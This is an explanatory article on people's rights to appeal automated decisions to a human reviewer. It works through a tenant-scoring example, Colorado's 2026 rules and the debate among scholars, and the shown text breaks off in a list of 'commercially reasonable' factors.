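# Appealing AI decisions to a human, and the deployer's liability when the appeal is weak

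## How an automated decision is made and appealed

Banks, employers, landlords, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use software to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. A growing number of laws let a person ask a human to reconsider a decision that goes against them, such as a refused loan, a cut in benefits or a closed account. This request is an appeal, and the human who decides it is the reviewer, whom some writers call an appellate judge by analogy with the courts. The reviewer has to be able to change the result, so an employee who can only explain why the software refused a loan is not a reviewer.

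The deployer is the organisation that uses software to make or shape the decision, and the developer is the organisation that builds or supplies that software. One company can be both. There can also be several developers in a row, as when a firm builds a tenant-screening product on another firm's language model and sells it to landlords. An adverse decision refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something the person sought or already had. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an August 2026 draft that the state has since revised and adopted, gives the example of a tenant who gets the apartment but has to pay a $2,500 deposit, where others paid as little as $1,500 for a unit of the same size.

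### From record to refusal

A case from the same draft, slightly adapted, shows every stage of an appeal. A landlord uses a scoring system to decide which leases to renew. The system uses each tenant's recorded rule violations and rent payments to predict who is likely to stop paying. It marks one tenant as a poor risk, and the landlord declines to renew the lease. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of the violations, but the landlord's records do not show that.

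As an invented example, suppose the system starts every tenant at 100 points, subtracts 15 for each recorded violation and 10 for each late payment, and labels anyone below 60 a poor risk. This tenant has three recorded violations and one late payment, so the score is 45. The investigation cleared the tenant of two of the three violations. If the system had counted only the remaining one, the score would have been 75 and the landlord would have renewed. Real systems usually combine more factors in less transparent ways, but they work in much the same order, calculating a score from the data and then applying a threshold to reach a decision.

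Different people act at each of these steps. The landlord's staff log the violations. The developer chooses which factors count and how heavily. The landlord often picks the threshold, working from the developer's suggested setting, and this is as much a choice about how much risk to accept as a technical one. With a threshold of 40, the tenant would have kept the lease, although the score would have been just as wrong. An employee then sends the letter, or the software sends it automatically. The mistake entered at the first step, when staff recorded the accusations but not their outcomes, and nobody at the later steps could see it.

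### From notice to remedy

The appeal begins with a notice in which the landlord has to tell the tenant what it decided, why, and what part the system played. A tenant can answer a letter that cites three rule violations, but not one that says only that they "did not meet our internal criteria". The August draft similarly treated a reference to internal standards or policies as insufficient and called for the principal reasons, including any score.

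A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston shows what happens when this information is missing. The school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The company that designed the system would not release its code or method, which it regarded as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union went to court and successfully argued that their constitutional right to due process had been violated because they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*).

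After receiving the notice, the tenant can ask for the data behind the decision. In Colorado's example, the tenant discovers the gap only at this point. The tenant then has two routes, which are easy to confuse.

One option is to ask the landlord to correct the record. If the landlord removes the two cleared violations and runs the system again, the score rises to 75 and the dispute ends. However, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, Colorado lets people correct wrong facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The tenant therefore has to dispute the entries behind the 45 rather than the score itself. The landlord may reply that the entries are accurate, since neighbours did report three violations on those dates. The database may also have no field for the outcome of an investigation, which would leave nowhere to record that two of the violations were cleared.

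The tenant can also appeal by explaining what is wrong, attaching the letter that closed the investigation and asking a person to decide again. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the adopted Colorado rules give the deployer 10 days to confirm that it has received the request and 45 days to finish the review. A lease can run out in that time, so much may depend on whether the landlord grants a stay, which suspends the decision until the reviewer has ruled. Without a stay, the tenant can win the appeal after moving out and find someone else living in the apartment. The August draft called for a stay "where possible", which leaves room for interpretation.

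The reviewer then confirms or changes the decision and gives reasons. If the tenant wins, the obvious remedy is a renewed lease. If the apartment is no longer available, the landlord may have to look for another unit or pay compensation, but neither restores the tenant's original position.

The last stage is to fix the fault behind the wrong decision, which organisations can easily skip once the person who complained is satisfied. The landlord's database still has no field for the results of investigations, so the next tenant cleared by an investigation will get the same low score. The appeal alone does not fix this. Somebody at the landlord has to add the field, look for past tenants with the same problem and tell the developer. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviewing individual decisions may fail to reveal faults embedded in an algorithm, such as a bias against some group, and suggest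 that third-party audits may suit that task better.

### A human before the decision and a human after it

Many organisations already have a person look at the software's output before acting on it. In hiring, Staney writes, the tool usually ranks the candidates and a recruiter decides, and talent managers describe this as their safeguard. The landlord could also have a property manager sign off every refusal.

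Such an approver does a different job from a reviewer who hears appeals. The approver handles every case, or every refusal, often quickly, and works from the same file as the software. In the tenant's case, that file showed three violations but did not include the letter that closed the investigation, so a conscientious manager who read all of it would probably still have signed. The reviewer sees far fewer cases and also has the tenant's own account of what went wrong. That account helps only if the appeal form has room for it and the reviewer reads it.

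The law also treats the two roles differently. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They do not apply if a human is properly involved before the decision, so in that case they do not require an appeal. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. A business covered by the rules must, with some exceptions, let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human afterwards.

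When a manager agrees with the software, it is hard to tell from outside whether the manager weighed the file and reached the same view or glanced at the score and signed. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Colorado's drafters responded with a presumption that the software influenced the outcome, which the deployer can rebut with evidence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the October version of this presumption applied even when a trained person had reached the same conclusion on independent grounds, and so weakened the incentive to use human review at all. The objection has some force, but a signature alone does not show whether the person reached the conclusion independently.

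### Fresh review and a check of the system

A reviewer can handle an appeal in two ways. In a fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo* review, the reviewer decides the case again from the evidence, including anything the person has added. In a system check, the reviewer determines only whether the software worked as designed in that case.

Suppose the landlord's reviewer runs a check. The records show three violations and one late payment, and the system counted them correctly. The subtraction is right, 45 is below 60, and the software applied the correct threshold, so the reviewer confirms the refusal. A more thorough check would produce the same result, because the error lies in what the records leave out and the check takes the records as given. Only a fresh review can help this tenant. In a fresh review, the reviewer reads the letter, sees that two of the three violations should not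 count, and considers whether one violation and one late payment are reason enough to end a tenancy. Colorado's August draft makes the same point about its own example, where examining the software would not be meaningful because the software would still lack the information that mattered.

The draft compares this case with two others. In the first, the tenant has no violations and has always paid in full and on time, and the data are all correct, but the system still predicts trouble. A check is useful here because the score should be 100 on the invented scale, so a score of 45 means the software has a fault, and finding it may help other tenants too. If the landlord cannot repair the system, the reviewer would decide the case afresh under the draft's approach. A fresh review without the check would probably also have favored this tenant, since the file shows a perfect payment record, but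 it might have left the fault in place.

In the remaining case, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off, and under the draft the review could stop there. The landlord's system also worked properly, so the difference between the two cases is that the tenant brought evidence of a missing fact and the shopper did not. The kind of review a person gets may therefore depend on how well they argue at the outset, and a tenant who never asked for the data would not know what to argue.

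Meaningful human review, a phrase that recurs in these laws, is review by a person with the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome. A check can meet that description when the complaint is about a malfunction, but not when it is about an incomplete record, however senior the reviewer.

### Inside the organisation, outside it and in court

So far the landlord has been reviewing its own decision, which is called an internal appeal. This is usually the quickest kind of appeal, but its weakness is that the reviewer works for the party that made the mistake. To limit this weakness, the August draft called for a reviewer who, where feasible, had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had.

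Lyons and colleagues describe a fuller set of routes for challenging a decision in Australian administrative law, which governs how public agencies treat individuals. A person refused a visa or a welfare payment usually starts with an internal review by the agency. They may then go to an outside tribunal, if legislation gives it the power to hear that type of case. The agency and the tribunal both consider the facts, law and policy to judge whether the decision was right, and the tribunal can replace it with a new one. A court considers only whether the agency made its decision lawfully. If not, the court can order the agency to decide again but does not make the new decision itself.

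Like a check of the system, court review does not reconsider the merits of the decision. The court determines whether the decision was lawful, while a system check determines whether the software ran as designed. Software that runs as designed can still produce an unlawful decision.

A private landlord's tenant has fewer ways to challenge a decision than an Australian visa applicant. Colorado's law gives the tenant an internal review but no new right to sue. Staney notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold. Other laws still apply, and the August draft stated explicitly that holding a review does not protect the landlord from liability under them, for instance if the original decision was unlawful.

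### Checking the system beforehand

Besides correcting mistakes on appeal, deployers try to prevent them through due diligence, which includes testing, auditing, vendor checks and impact assessment before and during the system's use. The landlord might compare old scores with what tenants went on to pay, check whether the system errs more often for some groups, and ask the developer how it handles disputed violations. Much of this depends on what the developer is willing to disclose. Colorado's law requires developers to give deployers information on intended and inappropriate uses, training data, known limitations and how to carry out a meaningful review, according to Mondaq's summary, *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act*.

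How much due diligence the law should require is unsettled. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the 2026 law that replaced it dropped all of these requirements and focused on telling people about adverse outcomes. What happens after a refusal therefore matters more.

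Even very good due diligence could have missed this tenant's case. Testing shows how a system performs across many people, and a system that predicts missed rent well on average can still be badly wrong about someone whose file is incomplete. Appeals are meant to catch such cases, but people disagree about whether they do. The argument is mostly about two figures, the appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that people appeal) and the reversal rate (the share of decided appeals that end in the person's favour). Either figure can mislead. For example, a landlord might refuse 1,000 renewals, 100 of them by mistake. If ten of the wrongly refused tenants appeal and eight win, the reversal rate is high, at 80 per cent, but 92 of the 100 mistakes remain uncorrected.

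The other dispute is over who pays for mistakes that the appeal does not correct. Unless a law shifts the loss, it falls on the tenant, who has to find a new home. The landlord may say that it tested the system carefully, bought it from a reputable developer and offered an appeal. The tenant may answer that none of this helped, because the reviewer checked the arithmetic without opening the letter.

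## Three views of what a human appeal can achieve

Scholars disagree about how much this kind of appeal can achieve, even if the landlord's reviewer opens the letter. Some argue that a good appeal corrects mistakes the software could not have noticed and gives people an answer they have a right to. Others think human review makes bad systems look safe and leaves junior staff to take the blame. Still others argue that people who override an accurate system mostly make its results worse, so the effort would be better spent on the system itself.

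### Appeals as a correction and an answer

Supporters of human appeals argue that people should be able to contest automated decisions before a human who can change them. The person affected often knows something that the software's record leaves out, and a human reviewer can consider it even if the system's designers didn't foresee it. Supporters also argue that someone who suffers a serious setback because of an organisation's decision has a claim to a hearing and to reasons, whether or not these make the decision more accurate.

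A case reported by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows why this is persuasive. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, which cost her federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when one person looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story and finds it troubling, but argues against the right it seems to support.

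In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the legal case for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the US constitutional guarantee that limits how government can take away a person's liberty or property. American proposals had relied mostly on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban would add the individual right to these, and they see merit in applying it to private companies too. They compare existing schemes that handle large numbers of disputes, including those over credit card charges and online copyright complaints. Private companies already do much of this work, so due process outside government is less novel than it sounds.

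The legal scholar Marco Almada would start earlier, with "contestability by design". According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), this means that developers involve a representative sample of stakeholders while they build the system, which should expose risks early and leave fewer decisions to contest. People would also get information about each decision and a way to challenge it, perhaps through an on-screen form. A tenant who helped design the landlord's system might have asked what happens to violations that an investigation later dismisses, and the database might then have had a field to record the dismissal.

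Lyons and colleagues studied what organisations expect from appeals by analysing responses to a 2019 Australian government paper that proposed contestability as a core principle of AI ethics. They examined the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting decisions or a related term. The submissions agreed that contestability protects individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, but differed on whether it is valuable in itself or as a means to accountability and fairness. Most described appeals to the complaints bodies, tribunals and courts that already review human decisions, and few discussed whether these would suit automated ones. Most of the submissions came from academics and businesses, so they provide little evidence of what people who have lost a benefit or a home would want.

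A person's claim to an answer does not depend on whether the appeal changes the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which deals with AI in the courts, distinguishes between contesting a decision as a way to correct errors and as a form of respect for the person. An appeal process that never changed an outcome would correct no errors, but it could still show respect if the reviewers listened and gave real reasons. However, reviewers who never changed a decision would soon struggle to convince people that they were listening and that their reasons were real.

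Supporters also expect appeals to improve the system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many others, and so save money in the long run. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme is a serious counterexample. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns by computer and sent people debt notices, leaving them to prove that they owed nothing. A tribunal overturned some debts because of faults in the scheme as a whole, but the government kept using it. The government admitted that the scheme was unlawful, but only after a class action, and many recipients had never contested their notices.

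Lyons and colleagues conclude that an appeal should be the last line of defence. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on governments that have used their appeals process as a reason to resist reform. Part of this criticism does not apply to Kaminski and Urban, who never proposed relying on appeals alone. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* offers another answer by calling for group rights to contest AI systems, which would take some of the burden off each individual. The class action against robo-debt was roughly this kind of challenge, and it achieved what the individual appeals had not.

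### Human review as false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines the role that 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, give to humans. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get round such a rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. The documents share an assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

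Green argues that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, citing research on how they use algorithmic advice. Rules requiring human oversight still reassure lawmakers and the public, so agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to defend. When such a system does harm, the employee closest to the decision gets the blame instead of the people who chose the system. Green concludes that before using a system, an agency should have to justify it and show that any human check on it works.

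Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green considers judging a prediction harder than making one unaided. Agencies also want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the human, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the court was worried about that influence.

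Green's paper has only one paragraph on appeals, and it is critical of them. People have to ask for a review after the harm has happened, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The remedy can be slow, and the reviewer is likely to be as poor at judging the algorithm as anyone else.

Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such employees a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Green would not excuse staff altogether, but would judge them by what could reasonably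 be expected of them.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the same pattern in the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing which station was in control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers. A reviewer is in a similar position, with much less at stake, when the screen shows a score of 45 in large type and the tenant's letter as an unopened attachment.

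Kaminski also co-wrote the argument for a right to contest AI, so these positions are not opposed. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether humans or machines should decide, but they object to listing what each does better and assuming that a combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, with people too slow to keep up and too deferential to object.

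Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind for the human, several of which need different kinds of reviewer. A reviewer who corrects errors needs evidence and time, while one who justifies the decision needs to understand how the system reached it. The human might also be there to protect people's dignity, slow the process down, preserve jobs or bear legal responsibility. Because that last role requires only a named person, Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role and to regulate the whole system, including its design and training.

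More recent work supports the complaint about blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human oversight fails and finds that the causes are often outside the human's control. It urges lawmakers in the UK and EU to assign responsibility accordingly and avoid unproductive "scapegoating". *Humans Outside the Loop* would go further and shift liability to the people outside the loop.

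Green's remedy has two stages. In the first, the agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. A proven algorithm could largely take over a routine decision, but an unproven one could not be used where discretion matters. An agency that wanted staff and software to work together would have to run experiments showing that the combination improves decisions. In the second stage, the public or an accountable body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

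This remedy falls short as a substitute for appeals in two ways. It is designed for public agencies, and no council votes on a private landlord's scoring system. More importantly, approval comes before use, so it cannot help a tenant whose record turns out to be wrong two years later. Green's evidence also applies better to the manager who signs refusals than to the reviewer who hears appeals, because the paper defines oversight as human judgment at the moment the algorithm produces its result. Noticing that a tenant's letter contradicts the record is a different skill from sensing that a prediction is wrong.

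Despite these objections, if a landlord relies on an appeal to make its system acceptable, it could still be reasonable to require evidence that the appeal catches mistakes. The landlord could test this, for instance, by planting known errors in test cases.

### Human overrides as a source of error

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that automated decisions can be badly wrong but doubts that a human should make the final decision. Well-designed software often makes fewer mistakes than people on tasks that either could do. A human who reviews its decisions will correct some errors and introduce others, and reviews cost money that could go towards better software. Huq judges a right to human review by the total number of mistakes and who suffers from them, so he thinks it is a bad policy whenever it makes those results worse overall.

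The earlier example of the landlord's 1,000 refusals shows how this could happen. The landlord refused 100 tenants by mistake, ten of them appealed and eight won. Suppose 50 of the 900 tenants whom the landlord was right to refuse also appeal, and 12 persuade the reviewer. The appeals then remove eight mistakes and add 12, raising the total from 100 to 104. To lower the total, the reviewer would have to get fewer than eight of those 50 cases wrong, or under 16 per cent. But this calculation treats all mistakes alike. Losing a home is probably worse for a tenant than a late payer is for a landlord, and anyone who thinks so might prefer the 104 mistakes to the original 100.

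Huq relies on several studies in which professionals made predictions worse by overriding a scoring tool, and on the history of federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion produces inconsistency, but weaker evidence about appeals, because the judges were doing ordinary sentencing, not reconsidering a decision in light of something new.

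Both sides have cited the case of Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MiDAS software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 per cent of the automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case, and present this as a warning against leaving humans out. Huq's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, written for general readers in Psyche, makes the opposite point and puts the software's error rate at about 85 per cent. A process that is wrong 44 per cent of the time is not much better than tossing a coin, and the question is whether any affordable system could detect fraud reliably. Both readings are fair, but the figures do not show how much human review reduced errors, since the reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases.

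The same essay argues that appeals can increase inequality. When exam boards replaced cancelled exams with predicted grades in 2020, some families were better placed than others to challenge the results. If the predictions already favoured wealthy schools, individual appeals would raise some wealthy students' low grades and leave inflated grades unchanged. Psyche's essay therefore recommends challenging the whole system, through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

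Huq calls the alternative a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the common performance standards of its industry. Huq also doubts that a human hearing is more dignified. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may go through a person's failings and rank them in a few minutes. Another program may explain the software's decision better than an official could, in which case the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose survey Crootof and colleagues cite, did find that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to them whether the data had been collected for that decision or compiled by a third party.

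In a response to the Australian government quoted by Lyons and colleagues, National Australia Bank warned that appeals can let bias into a decision, and that a decision remade by a human may not be reproducible. A bank has an obvious interest in fewer appeals, but the concern about consistency is still valid, since two reviewers reading the same letter may reach different results. The bank also wanted the same accountability for human and AI decisions. Applied literally, this would give customers as much right to challenge a refusal by software as one by a loan officer.

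Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Automated decisions also tend to favour what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They concede that humans often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output. Huq accepts that software should not make decisions with an ethical component, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The two sides would probably disagree about how to classify tenancy decisions, which involve predicting whether a tenant will pay but also raise the moral question of whether one proven violation justifies ending a lease.

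A right to a well-calibrated system would not have helped the tenant, because the error was in the record. Huq acknowledges that human review can catch this kind of error by drawing on what the person knows, but argues that the gains may not outweigh the new mistakes it introduces. That balance could be different for landlords than for judges.

### Letting a machine hear the appeal

If human reviewers are slow and inconsistent, software could replace them. Almada suggests that a "trusted third party algorithm" could review decisions. According to Lyons and colleagues, such an algorithm could test whether the original system had followed its own rules without exposing the developer's trade secrets. It would also avoid some problems that the Australian submissions associated with human reviewers, such as fatigue and difficulty handling large numbers of appeals.

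In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons and colleagues ask whether such a review would produce the same decision again. In the tenant's case it would, because a program that tests only whether the software followed its rules is only a faster check of the system.

A program that read the tenant's letter and decided the case afresh would not have this weakness, and current language models can read such a letter. Much of the argument against machine decisions dates from before 2024 and concerns tools that turn fixed data into a score, so the objection that a machine cannot take in new evidence is now much weaker. Other objections remain. Two systems trained on the same past decisions may miss the same things, so the second would need to be independent in practice. Someone also has to decide how much a dismissed accusation should count, and a landlord could set up the second program to be as strict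 as the first.

However well the program performed, it would not satisfy people who believe that respect requires a human listener. Lyons and colleagues expect automated reviews to attract the same complaints about dignity and fairness as automated decisions. But they also note that few submissions mentioned human bias, and ask whether the demand for human review reflects a "humanity-fetishism" that treats human decision-makers as special.

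### The facts in dispute

No study can determine whether people are owed a human answer even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, starting with who appeals. The outcome in the landlord example depended on 10 wrongly refused tenants and 50 rightly refused ones appealing. If most appeals come from people with good grounds, even a mediocre reviewer will do more good than harm. If they come mainly from people with money and confidence, appeals could reduce mistakes without helping the poorest tenants.

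The studies that Green and Huq rely on mostly examine people second-guessing a prediction. Supporters of appeals need evidence that reviewers do better when given a new fact, and that they can tell a tenant with a real grievance from one who merely has a convincing story.

Green thinks design and training are likely to improve human review somewhat, for example by asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, but notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Crootof and colleagues are more hopeful about regulation that covers the whole system, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes. Those industries have strong reasons to invest in safety because their failures are visible and expensive, whereas a wrongly refused lease is neither visible to the landlord nor expensive for them.

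## What the law requires of a human review

Laws on human review differ mainly in which decisions they cover. Some cover only decisions that software made alone, so a landlord can avoid them by giving a manager a real part in every refusal. Others also cover decisions that software merely influenced. The laws also differ in how closely they regulate the reviewer. Colorado's first draft rules covered this at length, whereas the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers it in part of one sentence.

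| Law | When it applies | Reviewer | Information | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | Trained person with authority to override | Person gets reasons and data, and can add evidence | 45 days | January 1, 2027 (enforcement on hold) |
| California, section 7221(b)(1) | Significant decision without human involvement, where the business offers no opt-out | Person who can interpret the output and overturn the decision | Person can add information | 45 days, extendable to 90 | January 1, 2027 |
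| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A human acting for the deployer | Person can give their view | One month, extendable by two | May 25, 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A human acting for the deployer | Person learns about the decision and can respond | One month, extendable by two | February 5, 2026 |
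| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platform restricts content or an account, or rejects a report | Qualified staff, not software alone | Platform gives reasons; user can complain for six months | No fixed number of days | February 17, 2024 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision about a platform worker that software took or supported | The platform, through people able to explain and change decisions | Written reasons for the most serious decisions | Two weeks | December 2, 2026, through national law |
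| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk system | Trained overseer during use, but no appeal reviewer | Explanation of the system's role | None | December 2, 2027 for Article 26 |

### How Colorado wrote its rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, usually called SB 26-189, creates the right to a human review and leaves much of the detail to the attorney general. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office had to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, and filed its first draft on August 11, 2026. A revised draft came out on October 6, and a public hearing followed on October 26.

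The rule on human review was numbered 7.7 in the August draft and 8.7 in the October draft. Crenshaw, commenting on the October draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, still called the rule more prescriptive than the statute, so the state had evidently not reduced it to the statute's wording. The time limits Staney reports from the adopted rules match those in the August draft. The other details below come from the August draft unless stated otherwise. They show what the state first thought a proper review needed, but a deployer has to follow the adopted text.

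Businesses objected to the timetable as much as to the content. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that its members might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date, too little to find and train reviewers and give them access to the evidence. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office replied only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise is not binding. The lenders have a fair point about the detailed requirements, but since May the statute had called for trained reviewers with authority to override decisions, so a company could have started recruiting before it knew what records to keep.

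### When a person in Colorado can ask for a review

The right to human review arises when software "materially influenced" an adverse decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the law has no general exemption for decisions a human has reviewed. A deployer might still avoid the law's requirements by showing that someone examined every output along with the inputs and reached an independent judgment.

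In August the state asked for views on two tests for when the software's influence on a decision counts. The first would count any influence that was not trivial or incidental. The second would weigh the software's output against everything else the decision-maker had considered, and would take into account whether that person knew the subject, looked at the other information independently and had authority to disagree. Business groups preferred the second, and the October draft adopted it.

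SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), submitted on behalf of investment banks, brokers and asset managers, also asked that the software's influence not count if other factors had played a "significant" role. The state's wording required a "significantly larger" role. Suppose a property manager gives equal weight to the software's score and to an interview. The interview's role is significant but not significantly larger than the score's, so the tenant could appeal under the state's wording but probably not under SIFMA's.

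Under the October draft, the software was presumed to have influenced the outcome whenever the decision-maker had seen a matching output. Crenshaw lists several ways to rebut this presumption, including a hard cut-off that the deployer applies consistently. The Chamber wanted to go further and exclude tools that apply criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because such tools have no discretion.

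That reasoning is sound about the software, but it doesn't account for errors in the data. The landlord's scoring system has no discretion either, and it still rejected a tenant because of two violations that an investigation had dismissed. Under the Chamber's proposal, this tenant might have had no right to a review.

Consumer groups took the opposite position. In July, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) argued that the law should still cover a decision when the person involved acts as a "rubber stamp". They also asked the state to judge whether an outcome was adverse from the point of view of the person affected. Otherwise the deployer would decide which of its own decisions people could challenge. In their broadest example, they suggested that someone who received an equally good result could still have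 suffered an adverse outcome because a machine had narrowed their choices. This is harder to accept, because a reviewer would have nothing to correct.

### Who may review

The August draft required the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker only "whenever feasible". Its ban on steering by senior managers and its protection of the reviewer from retaliation had no such condition. The draft did not define steering. A manager who tells the reviewer to reject an appeal is plainly steering, but a bonus for keeping reversals low could have the same effect without anyone mentioning a particular tenant.

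Reviewers also had to be trained in making accurate and objective decisions, in the information the software considers and the factors the statute lists, and in the field itself. Their training in the field had to be deep enough for them to recognise when further evidence would help and to understand that evidence. More serious decisions required more expertise, so a reviewer of refused medical treatment would need to know more than a reviewer of refused store cards.

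Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the Chamber's September response to the August draft, that the independence requirement is not in the statute and would be hard to meet for small businesses and in specialised fields with few qualified people. SIFMA also wanted competence and authority to matter more than a separate place in the organisation, and asked the state to accept existing complaints processes. A landlord with two employees may have nobody independent, which is presumably why the draft said "whenever feasible". A large bank has less of an excuse, and a complaints department that cannot approve a loan would fail the test of authority, however competent its staff.

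The Chamber describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. The August draft also treats the duty to consider relevant and available primary evidence as part of the statutory definition. A business that relied on the Chamber's description could appoint a suitable reviewer but fail to give them that evidence.

The draft also barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The Chamber replied that this would make reviews slow and expensive for insurers and lenders with thousands of refusals, and that reviewers should be free to use tools that support their own judgment. The ban is hard to reconcile with another part of the rule, which lets a deployer repair a faulty system and run the decision again. It would also be difficult to apply to a language model that finds the tenant's letter in a long file or translates it.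 If the same model recommended an outcome, the reviewer could defer to it as well as to the original system. Banning only recommendations and scores would address this danger without forcing reviewers to search files by hand.

### What the reviewer has to look at

Under the August draft, the reviewer had to choose whichever kind of review could change the outcome. The reviewer had to consider the person's own evidence if information was missing, and probably also if the software had used the wrong factors or the case was unusual.

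Correction was a separate route under the draft. Once the person had corrected the data, the deployer had to repeat the decision process with the new data and send the result. If the deployer had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person only had to say it was wrong to have it corrected. That rule would not have settled the landlord's case, because the landlord's own staff had logged the violations.

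Good practical reasons support this. The shopper has lost very little and can apply elsewhere, and a full reconsideration could cost more than the store earns from the card. Credit cut-offs also work only if the lender applies them to everyone.

The stated reason is more troubling than the result because a deployer could quote it in a far more serious case, such as the loss of a home. It depends on the system having functioned, not on the stakes being low. The example is also hard to reconcile with the draft's reading of the statute, which has the reviewer consider available primary evidence. That evidence may include the payment history behind the credit score, which the store's reviewer never looked at.

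The shopper also could not easily correct the score, because Colorado's correction right does not cover scores. But the October draft required the deployer to tell people, within fifteen days, which third parties held relevant data that the deployer did not, and how to exercise their rights with each. The shopper could then correct an error at the credit bureau and apply again. The Chamber wanted to limit this list to the company that had supplied the data directly, which might leave the shopper to trace the original error alone.

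SIFMA would have let businesses refuse human review for some high-volume decisions, such as rejecting job or credit card applications. The business would have had to state clearly which criteria led to the rejection. A credit card rejection usually depends on a few figures, while software may reject a job applicant because it misread a career history. Knowing the criterion would help the applicant spot the mistake, but nobody would have to reconsider the application.

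### The "commercially reasonable" limit

Colorado's statute gives a right to human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The August draft listed seven factors for deciding this:

- the type of review required
- how much harm the decision did
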